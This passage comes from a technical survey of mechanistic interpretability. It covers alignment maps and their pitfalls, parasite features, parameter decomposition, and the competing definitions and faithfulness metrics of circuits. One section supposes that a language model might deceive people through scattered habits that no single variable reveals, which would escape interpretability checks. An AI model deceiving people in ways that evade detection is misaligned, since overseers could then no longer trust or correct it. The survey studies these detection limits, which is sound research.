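In the extreme case, the map has no restrictions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a map can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The network must be large enough for the algorithm to fit, each layer must keep enough information to distinguish all inputs, and it must be possible to produce every output from every layer. Roughly speaking, the proof works because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself. If every input produces a different activation, an unrestricted map can identify the input from the activation, compute the value of any variable the researcher chooses, and put that value in the coordinates to be swapped.

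This happens in practice too. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so the next word should be the recipient's name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible non-linear map, the swaps matched the algorithm's predictions perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small network trained on the same–different task, the variables looked much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones when the map was a rotation. With a non-linear map, that difference disappeared.

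The dilemma in the title is that the theorem doesn't apply if the search is restricted to linear maps, but a linear search could miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, as the small recurrent networks studied by Csordás and colleagues do.

Geiger and colleagues reply by connecting the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Under a loose enough definition, Putnam and Searle argued, an ordinary physical object runs almost any program, because someone can always invent a map from its states to the program's. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map passes the test, since the map lets a researcher control the network. But they argue that not every such map explains what the network does. Suppose a child succeeds at the same–different task with shapes and faces. If the child represents sameness, and can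 tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also succeed with arrows. An explanation that fits only the shapes and faces already tested gives no reason to expect this.

Sutter and colleagues' own results support the reply, since their non-linear map failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Linear maps have done better by this standard. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict where a model would succeed on altered versions of a task. They also wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, so a linear search may not miss much for now.

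The reply deals well with unrestricted maps, but it makes passing the test a matter of degree. The map for the random models succeeded on new sentences as long as the names were familiar. A researcher therefore has to decide how different the new inputs must be, which the theory doesn't specify.

### Parasite features

A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers found that linear maps can also mislead. For example, suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first is −3 if the subject of the sentence is a man and 3 if it is a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines the verb: the network writes "is" if the number is negative and "are" if it is positive. The second number is −1 for one person, so "the man" gives (−3, −1), "the woman" gives (3, −1), and the network correctly continues both with "is".

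Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives new axes along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The man's activation has a value of −2.83 on the first axis, and the woman's has a value of 1.41. If a researcher copies the woman's value into the man's activation and rotates back, the result is (0, 2), and the network continues with "are". The swap makes the network appear to use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, which it never does.

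Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found one for this absurd grammatical rule in Pythia 1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates.

A more worrying case came from addition, where researchers had seriously expected to find the proposed variable. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the calculation carries a one into the tens column. In 18 + 11, it carries nothing. If a model has a variable for the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers could not find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations alone, but the swaps worked much better with the slightly more flexible map.

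But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues ablated the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Ablating two random dimensions had about as little effect. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model could have compensated. But they also moved activations around the plane of those two dimensions to see how the answers changed. The original sums all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The carry separated the sums along one direction, while the answer changed along the perpendicular direction. When they repeated this for a variable the model does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, each prompt already lay in the region that produced its own verb.

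A successful swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient for calling something a variable of the network. In terms of the definition at the start of this section, a parasite feature has an input side and an output side, but only the researcher's map connects them.

### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Autoencoders and alignment maps both search a network's activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing up the weights instead, an approach now called parameter decomposition. The method treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into components, each of which should be one mechanism. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

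For example, a layer might multiply its first input by 3 and its second by 5. Its grid of weights is the sum of two grids, one that does only the first multiplication and one that does only the second. For the input (1, 0), a researcher can remove the second grid without changing the output. In a language model, Braun and colleagues expect the fact that the sky is blue to be a single component, even if it is spread over several layers. Removing that component should not change the output for inputs that don't involve the fact.

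To find the components, the method estimates how much each one contributes to the output for a given input. It then runs the network with only the largest contributors and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's more closely.

Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, whether or not anyone recognises the property. This definition also offers a way to decide how many features there are. Suppose a network handles colour and shape separately. An autoencoder could still benefit from a "blue square" latent, but splitting the network's weights into components would gain nothing from a component for blue squares, because the components must add up to the weights, which contain no separate mechanism for blue squares.

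Taken literally, however, the definition excludes the loop counter, because a counter that runs the same way on every input is not activated by any property of the input. The researchers say that components are better thought of as steps in an algorithm than as representations of properties, which makes them more like lines of code than variables.

The first version of the method found the known mechanisms in three kinds of toy network, including Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, where each component corresponded to one feature. But it required a lot of computation and often gave the right answer only after extensive tuning. Its simplicity measure also depends on how the network is divided into layers, so it may work poorly on mechanisms spread over many layers.

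*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a version that takes less compute to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each piece is very simple, reading from one direction in a layer's input and writing to one direction in its output. The paper also made the test harder. Removing any combination of the pieces that the network doesn't need for an input should leave the output intact. The method's immediate predecessor checked random combinations, whereas the new method searches for the combination that disrupts the output most.

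Many of the resulting pieces were easy to interpret, and some spanned several attention heads. Two of them together detected the word "it" combined with a form of the verb "to be". The researchers also changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing the weights by hand, a good sign that they understood that part of the model. But the model has only 67 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that calling the pieces true mechanisms requires accepting that networks beyond toy examples have such mechanisms.

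### From memorised cases to true variables

One of the researchers who studied modular addition has since argued against expecting "feature" to refer to a single level of description, and places features on a spectrum instead. At one end, each feature stands for a single memorised input. Further along, each stands for a group of inputs that the network treats alike, as when a mathematician proves a theorem case by case. At the other end, each feature is a variable that the network's algorithm uses.

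Suppose the network that processes coloured shapes has seen 500 pictures and handles colour and shape separately. Its true variables are the three colours and three shapes. The nine combinations, such as "blue square", are a list of cases, and a list of 500 features, one for each picture, is pure memorisation. All three lists can correctly describe what the network does with those pictures, and a large enough sparse autoencoder might return even the list of 500.

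The accounts of modular addition fall on the same spectrum. Checking all 3,481 pairs describes the MLP one case at a time, while the integral describes it with a single rule. Yip and colleagues measure the difference by how much computation it takes to check the explanation. Brute force requires running the whole MLP once for every input, whereas the computation needed to check the integral grows only linearly with the number of weights.

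The cruder descriptions are still useful. A researcher who has established that a network treats all blue squares alike can test a few of them instead of every one. And sometimes no deeper description exists. No rule connects celebrities with their birthdays, so if a model gives those dates correctly, it has probably memorised them one by one, and one feature per fact is the right level of detail.

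However, the two lists differ in what they let us predict about new inputs. If the network sees its first yellow circle, the six-feature list gives us reason to expect that it will still recognise the circle. The list of nine combinations gives us no prediction because it doesn't include yellow circles. The argument for a spectrum is compatible with this difference, and Geiger and colleagues also judge explanations by how well they predict behaviour on new inputs. The choice of list can reasonably depend on the purpose, but the network's own variables are better than a list of cases for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

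### Knowledge without a variable

Smith's suggestion that a network can know things that no part of it represents comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. The representation is tacit if the knowledge shows only in how the system behaves, as with the chess program that moves its knights correctly without storing the rule.

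Dennett argued that not all knowledge can be explicit. A chess player may picture the board to choose a move, but the player still has to choose a move on the imagined board. If that took another inner picture, and that one yet another, the player would never move. At some point the system must simply act in the right way, without another picture. Smith adds the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. When it picks a move because a very deep search favoured it, the program has a variable for the chosen move but may have nothing that represents the reason.

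This shows that knowledge can be tacit, but not how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. AlphaZero's search is an explicit procedure outside its neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of that kind in a language model's weights. The modular addition network is arguably a better example. It represents the numbers explicitly, as angles, but no activation represents the rule that doubles an angle. That rule exists only in how the weights of 512 neurons are arranged.

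The two views are compatible. A researcher can always describe tacit knowledge as a list of cases, for instance by recording a chess program's move in every position tested. The cases would then be the researcher's way of organising the behaviour, and a search for the network's own variable would find nothing. Smith worries that this could be true of the things people most want to detect, such as goals or deception. A bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce, although nothing in it represents that goal. If a language model similarly deceived people through many separate habits, a search for a "deception" variable could fail. The habits would still have to be in the weights, so parameter decomposition might find them, but perhaps only as many components with nothing to show that they belong together.

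## The different things called circuits

To explain what a network does with its features, researchers need to know how its parts affect one another as well as what the features are. They call an account of those effects a circuit. Most circuits are graphs, with parts of the network as nodes and the connections between them as edges. But researchers have chosen the parts, connections and inputs in at least six ways, so a circuit in one sense may not be a circuit in another.

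### Features joined by weights

In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues used "circuit" for a set of features and the weights that connect them. Each feature is a node, either a neuron or a direction, and edges between nodes in adjacent layers carry the weights. The weight between two directions is the product of the weight matrix between their layers and both directions. Suppose the first neuron in one layer feeds only the first neuron in the next, with a weight of 2, and the second feeds only the second, with a weight of 1. The edge from the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the same direction in the next layer then has a weight of 0.6 × 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.36.

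In InceptionV1, an edge is usually a small grid of weights, such as five by five, because a neuron can respond differently to an earlier feature depending on whether that feature is above it, below it or to one side. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit across four layers that detects dogs' heads facing either left or right. Its left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other. Some of its neurons detect a head together with a neck, and their weights are positive only where the head is on the correct side of the neck. The weights show that the network is more selective than a detector of any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, although more direct connections also bypass the two pathways.

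The weights are the same for every photograph, so a circuit of this kind describes the network on all inputs. It is also easy to test, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article in the same series, called weights "the fundamental thing you want to understand". However, a researcher can't interpret the weights without knowing what the nodes they connect stand for, and polysemantic neurons often make that impossible to know.

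### Two tables for one attention head

Attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1. How much information a head moves between two positions depends on the text, so a single fixed weight can't describe the connection. To handle this, Elhage and colleagues split each head's computation into two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what effect it has when it attends there.

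They began with transformers that have one layer of attention heads and no MLPs. Let *E* be the grid that turns tokens into vectors and *U* the grid that turns the final vector into a score for every token. Each head has four more grids. *Q* computes a short vector, the query, at the position the head is updating, and *K* computes another, the key, at each position it might attend to. *V* extracts the information to move, and *O* writes it into the residual stream. Leaving aside layer normalisation and the effects of position, the two circuits are:

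QK circuit = *E*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*KE*

OV circuit = *UOVE*

The QK and OV circuits are each a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK circuit is the attention score between the current token and an earlier one. An entry in the OV circuit is the change in one possible next token's score if the head attends only to a particular earlier token. If these tables are graphs, their nodes are tokens and their edges are the entries. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries per table.

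The tables cover every text the model could receive and can explain mistakes. Suppose a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and so makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. The OV circuit depends on "keep" and on the next token, but not on whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

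The tables are harder to read than the formulas suggest. Researchers at Anthropic tried to reproduce the results in 2024 and found that small details of training made a surprising difference. In their best runs, about 25 to 75 per cent of the strongest patterns were interpretable. They advised being suspicious of any table where less than about 10 per cent of these patterns are interpretable, because the researcher may be finding meaning in noise.

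### The induction head

In a two-layer model, an attention head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Suppose a model is given the meaningless sequence "violet anchor seven violet", with each word a single token. Many language models will predict "anchor" next, because "anchor" followed "violet" earlier. An induction head helps them do this.

In the simplest version, a head in the first layer copies information from each token to the next position, as in the invented "Nobel Peace" mechanism. The position of "anchor" then also contains the information that "violet" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, "violet", and its keys from the copied information. The key at "anchor" matches, so the head attends to "anchor" and raises the score of "anchor" as the next token. A one-layer model can't do this, because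 its keys contain no information about neighbouring tokens.

For Elhage and colleagues, the induction circuit consists of tables for the second-layer head. Its OV circuit has the same form as before, but its QK circuit now includes a path through the previous-token head, whose grids are *O*′ and *V*′:

*E*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*KO*′*V*′*E*

This table compares the current token with the token *before* the one the head might attend to. Its large entries should lie on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same, so that "violet" matches "violet". The OV circuit should also have a strong diagonal, so that attending to "anchor" promotes "anchor". The mechanism doesn't depend on these particular words, so it works on sequences that did not appear in training.

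The tables are too large to check entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them with eigenvalues. If a table multiplies some combination of tokens by a number and otherwise leaves it unchanged, that number is an eigenvalue. Tables that match or copy tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Both tables did for every induction head in their two-layer model, and the heads also behaved as predicted on random tokens repeated three times. Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a table copies every token, but together with the heads' behaviour they are strong evidence of copying.

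The term soon became less precise. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) called the induction head a circuit and then, in the same paragraph, the second of the circuit's two heads. They conceded that the earlier definition was vague and had named a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They redefined induction heads by behaviour because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs. Under the new definition, when a sequence of random tokens is repeated, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score.

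The new behavioural definition made it possible to look for induction heads in models of many sizes, but it doesn't specify how a head finds the right token to attend to. Elhage and colleagues had mentioned that some models might instead use an algorithm based on positional information. A head using that algorithm would pass the behavioural test but have a different QK circuit.

### A subgraph that performs a task

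*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) starts from a task and looks for the parts of GPT-2 Small that perform it. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, in this case "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one on more than 99 per cent of such sentences.

"Interpretability in the Wild" defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. This is coarser than the definition in "Zoom In", because the nodes are components of the model instead of features. In the circuit the paper describes, each node is an attention head at a particular token position, and each edge is the influence of one head on another or on the output.

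The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Together they carry out a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | 7 in total | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
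| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if researchers ablate the name movers |

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the edges. It is a version of activation patching that changes only what one part of the model sends to another. They took a head's output from a similar sentence with three unrelated names and substituted it along the direct route to a chosen target. They worked backwards, first finding the heads that directly affected the model's output, then the heads that affected where those heads attended, and so on.

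To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three different names. The average preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The full model scored "Mary" higher than "John" by 3.56 on average, and the circuit's margin was 0.46 smaller, or 87 per cent of the full model's. But the circuit is incomplete, because when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found differences of up to 3.09.

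The claim that 26 heads perform the task also needs qualification. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running, and ablating every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. The circuit also covers only sentences built from 15 templates. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time. They had predicted that a second mention would confuse a model that relies on detecting duplicates, but some heads also began attending to the extra "Mary", which their account of the circuit did not cover.

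Applied to "violet anchor seven violet", this approach would give an induction circuit whose nodes include the previous-token head at "anchor" and the induction head at the last "violet". One edge runs from the first head to the keys of the second, and another from the second head to the output. This graph identifies the heads that matter on repeated sequences, but it contains no tables, and researchers need further experiments to show that the heads match and copy tokens.

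The same head can also do something different in another circuit. In the sentence about Mary and John, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the token that followed the first "John". On a repeated random sequence, attending this way would help predict the next token. In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the place where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens, so recognising a familiar head in a new circuit does not fully explain what it does there.

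### Graphs of latents

Whole heads and MLPs are large units, and Barez and colleagues observe that most are not immediately understandable, so some researchers use the latents of sparse autoencoders as nodes. They train autoencoders at several places in a network and estimate how much each latent affects later latents and the output. An edge represents an effect on activations. The graph usually covers a task, with effects averaged over many examples.

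Measuring every effect separately would take far too many runs, so researchers often estimate them from two runs on contrasting inputs:

effect ≈ (change in output per unit of activation) × (activation on one input − activation on the other)

If a latent has an activation of 5 on one sentence and 1 on the other, and each extra unit raises the score of "Mary" by 0.2, its estimated effect is 0.8. This estimate can be badly wrong if the score doesn't keep changing at the same rate.

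Latents are often easier to name than attention heads, but graphs of latents can become very large. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) cites circuits of this kind, built by Marks and colleagues, that have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. The nodes also depend on the autoencoder's size and random seed, so two research groups could draw quite different graphs of the same computation without either making a mistake.

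The graph might also be too specific for induction. A latent that records "the previous token was violet" would be useful in our example but irrelevant to most other repeated sequences. A researcher could end up with a separate small circuit for each word, whereas the QK table shows one rule for all of them.

### Attribution graphs for one prompt

In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace the influences behind a model's answer to a single prompt. They compute these graphs on a substitute model that, according to Barez and colleagues, keeps the original attention heads and residual stream but replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and can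 contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

The main nodes are the latents active on the prompt, and the graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens and the predicted token. The edge from one latent to a later one measures direct influence:

edge = Σ *z* (*r* · *Jw*)

Here *z* is the activation of the earlier latent, *w* is the vector it writes at a given layer, and *r* is the vector the later latent reads with. The matrix *J* carries *w* through the residual stream and attention heads to where the later latent reads. The sum covers each layer the earlier latent writes to on the way. If *z* is 2, *w* arrives as (0.5, 0), and *r* is (0.6, 0.8), then the dot product of the two vectors is 0.3 and that layer contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

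The method holds the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had on this prompt, so that *J* is a fixed grid. Elhage and colleagues had already frozen attention patterns to study what heads move, separately from where they attend. The method also blocks routes through other latents, so an edge doesn't include influence that passes through an intermediate node.

Freezing attention hides part of the induction circuit from the graph. In "violet anchor seven violet", the graph can show that the token "anchor" contributed to the prediction "anchor", because the induction head moved information from that token. But the head attended to "anchor" because the earlier "violet" matched the final one, and that match is hidden in the frozen pattern. A two-layer model with no MLPs would also have no latents, so its graph could be little more than an edge from "anchor" to "anchor". It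 would correctly identify the source of the answer but omit the matching step that makes this induction. Gao and colleagues say the method does not fully explain attention patterns. They credit later work by Kamath and colleagues with some progress in tracing attention scores back through the queries and keys, but say that this doesn't usually produce simple circuits.

The graph is also only indirect evidence about the original model, because it describes a substitute in which a transcoder approximates the MLPs. Barez and colleagues warn that it may therefore cover only part of the original mechanism. Even for one prompt, researchers usually have to prune the graph and group its nodes before they can read it. But these graphs let them study production models on a wide range of behaviours, which nobody has managed by reading QK and OV tables.

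### Networks with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks to have small circuits. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

They define nodes as finely as possible. A node is a neuron, one entry in one of an attention head's vectors, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight. A neuron that reads from one entry and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges. In the circuit for Mary and John, by comparison, one node is a whole attention head, which contains almost 200,000 weights.

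The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error below a chosen level when every other node was fixed at its average. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A circuit of 12 nodes and nine edges does this almost perfectly. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's output as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The circuit's four central components have 41 connections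 to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

To decide whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two, the model uses a circuit that averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone would be, because they used the mechanism to find a failure they had not looked for when building the circuit.

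These circuits resemble those of "Zoom In" because researchers can interpret the individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. But a weight can be part of many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation from one task may not hold for another.

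The main drawback is that the models people use are not built this way. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

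### Where the meanings conflict

In every sense, a circuit picks out part of a computation and is supposed to help explain what the network does. The senses differ in where the edges come from, which inputs they cover and which network they describe:

| What "circuit" refers to | Source of the edges | Inputs covered | Network described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features joined by weights | Weights | All | Original |
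| QK and OV tables | Weights | All | Original |
| Subgraph of heads | Changes to activations | One task | Original |
| Graph of latents | Estimated effects on activations | Usually one task | Original, seen through autoencoders |
| Attribution graph | Weights and activations together | One prompt | Substitute |
| Small circuit in a sparse network | Weights, selected by ablation | One task | Specially trained |

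A connection can exist in the weights but have no effect when the model processes a particular prompt. If the weight between two features is 5 but the earlier feature is inactive, it contributes 5 × 0 = 0 to the later one. This connection belongs in a circuit of the kind Olah and colleagues described, but not in an attribution graph for that prompt. Conversely, path patching can show that one head influences another without identifying the weights responsible.

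Circuits also differ in which inputs they explain. Barez and colleagues distinguish task-level circuits from query-level ones, which explain the answer to a single prompt. If a model solves half the examples of a task in one way and half in another, a task-level circuit will include parts of both, although no single example needs them all. A query-level circuit will include only the method used for its prompt, so researchers can't tell from it that the other method exists.

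Researchers also disagree about whether they have to understand a subgraph's parts before calling it a circuit. Some automatic methods delete every edge in the computational graph whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount. They can return a working subgraph before anyone knows what a single node does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* defines circuits as subgraphs that implement specific algorithmic functions, so under that definition such a subgraph would be only a candidate until someone identified the algorithm. Even the circuit for Mary and John is not fully explained by that standard, since Wang and colleagues did not understand what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend.

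### One definition for components and features

The definition in Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey covers most of these cases. For a fixed computation, a circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph whose parts jointly contribute to that computation or to some behaviour. Its nodes can be components, such as attention layers and MLPs, or representational units, such as features. Its edges represent the flow or transformation of information.

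The definition allows both heads and features as nodes, which is useful because researchers have not settled which are the better units. A circuit can also mix the two. For example, an induction circuit could contain a feature for "the previous token was violet" and the attention head that uses it, which is arguably clearer than a graph made only of heads or only of features.

The drawback is that this definition rules out very little. A circuit doesn't have to be small, reproduce the behaviour by itself or be understandable to people. Even a whole network qualifies, since it is a subgraph of itself and its parts jointly contribute to everything it does. The survey discusses these standards when it covers how to find and test circuits, but doesn't include them in the definition. The definition also doesn't specify whether an edge is a weight, a measured effect or an estimated contribution,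 so two circuits with the same nodes could have different edges and both be correct.

Some established uses still don't fit the definition well. An attribution graph is a subgraph of the substitute model's computation, not of the original model's. The survey also gives QK circuits as an example, describing them as interactions that prioritize particular positions. That description works for a single prompt, but the tables Elhage and colleagues described are rules for every possible pair of tokens and don't belong to any fixed computation.

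These differences affect one of the field's larger claims, Olah and colleagues' speculation that similar circuits form in different networks. Induction heads are a favourite example. Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass their behavioural test in multi-layer models of every size they studied. This is good evidence that the behaviour is widespread, but weak evidence that large models have the same QK and OV tables as a two-layer model, because the researchers adopted the behavioural test where those tables were too hard to analyse.

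## What a circuit must pass, and whether there is only one

Researchers who propose a circuit have to show that it does what the network does and leaves out nothing important. Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit of 26 attention heads, which completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Researchers still use the team's terms for these tests, but now calculate the score for the first test in several ways.

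### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Call the whole model *M* and the circuit *C*. *F*(*M*) is the model's average margin, meaning the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. *F*(*C*) is the margin that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. *C* − *K* stands for the circuit without a set of parts *K*. The three tests are:

- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
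- Completeness: |*F*(*M* − *K*) − *F*(*C* − *K*)| is small for every set *K* of parts from the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part *v* of the circuit, there is some set *K* of its other parts for which |*F*(*C* − *K*) − *F*(*C* − *K* − *v*)| is large.

Wang and colleagues explain why faithfulness is not enough by imagining a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and has a margin of 4 if at least one works and 0 otherwise. The first circuit alone has a margin of 4, so it is perfectly faithful. But if *K* is the whole of that circuit, *C* − *K* is empty and has a margin of 0, while the rest of the model still has a margin of 4 because the second circuit works. The first circuit is therefore incomplete, and only the two together are complete. Removing a single part *v* of the first circuit from the pair has no effect while the second circuit is intact, but if *K* is the second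 circuit, removing *v* as well lowers the margin from 4 to 0, so the pair is also minimal.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to check, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues' circuit looked complete when they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, and only a search for the most damaging subsets showed that it was not. Faithfulness would have been a poor guide to completeness. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the full model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, yet it was less complete on the random and class-based tests. The search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

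### One circuit, two scores

Many researchers now report faithfulness as a proportion. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this formula:

faithfulness = (circuit's margin − margin with everything ablated) / (full model's margin − margin with everything ablated)

The result depends on the kind of ablation. Suppose a model completes sentences with names, and researchers measure its margin as the right name's score minus the score of "the". On one sentence, three parts of the model contribute to the margin. The first picks out the right name and adds 3 to its score. The second adds 2 to every name, because a name usually comes next in sentences like this. The third adds 1 to the last name mentioned, which happens to be the right one. The full model's margin is 6, and the proposed circuit contains only the first part.

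Under zero ablation, the other two parts contribute nothing, so the circuit's margin is 3. Under mean ablation over sentences with different names, the third part favours a different name each time, so its average adds almost nothing to any one name. The second part adds 2 to every name in every sentence, so its average is still 2, and the circuit's margin is 5.

| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
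|---|---|---|
| Circuit's margin | 3 | 5 |
| Margin with every part ablated | 0 | 2 |
| Circuit's margin as a share of the full model's | 50% | 83% |
| Faithfulness by the formula | 50% | 75% |

Both scores are valid, but they measure different tasks. Under zero ablation, the circuit must favor names over other words without help and also select the name, whereas under mean ablation it only has to select the name.

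The choice matters just as much for published circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Researchers have to decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate its parts or the connections between them, what values to substitute, and at which token positions. They also have to decide whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

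When Miller and colleagues varied these choices for Wang's circuit, the score moved far from the original 87 per cent. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed had a median well over 100 per cent, so the circuit gave "Mary" a larger lead over the wrong name than the full model did. Substituting values from other sentences gave lower scores than substituting averages, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, where the circuit ranked the wrong name above "Mary". Scores also varied widely between sentences under a single procedure, so an average near 100 per cent can hide many sentences on which the circuit does much better or worse than the model.

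Which circuit is correct can depend on the type of ablation, even when the model's algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program to compute what proportion of the characters so far are the letter *x*. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every text. Substituting a value from another text therefore changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need that connection. Setting the connection to zero destroys the positions, so the circuit does need it under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods that substitute values from other inputs, but judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to fall short. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit that matched their own ablation.

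The problem persists. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and substituting activations from other inputs give completely conflicting results for the same neurons in pretrained language models.

Researchers have responded by building benchmarks that standardise the procedure. Mueller and colleagues supply a particular second input for every example, and all users of the benchmark take substitute values from it. They also measure the faithfulness of the circuits a discovery method finds at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network to all of it, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve (higher is better), and the circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1 (zero is best). The two can disagree, because leaving out heads that work against the right answer can push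 faithfulness above 1, which improves the ratio but worsens the distance.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition between such methods, adopted both measures. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also uses both but objects to the second measure, because it can penalise a method for including parts that the method correctly identifies as having negative effects. A shared procedure makes scores comparable, but it can't determine which task a circuit ought to perform, since, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, the second input largely defines the task.

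### Counting every explanation in a tiny network

Even with the procedure fixed, more than one circuit may pass. Nobody can check every subgraph of a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They were studying identifiability, which is whether the evidence and the criteria in use single out one explanation.

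Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subgraph with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly.

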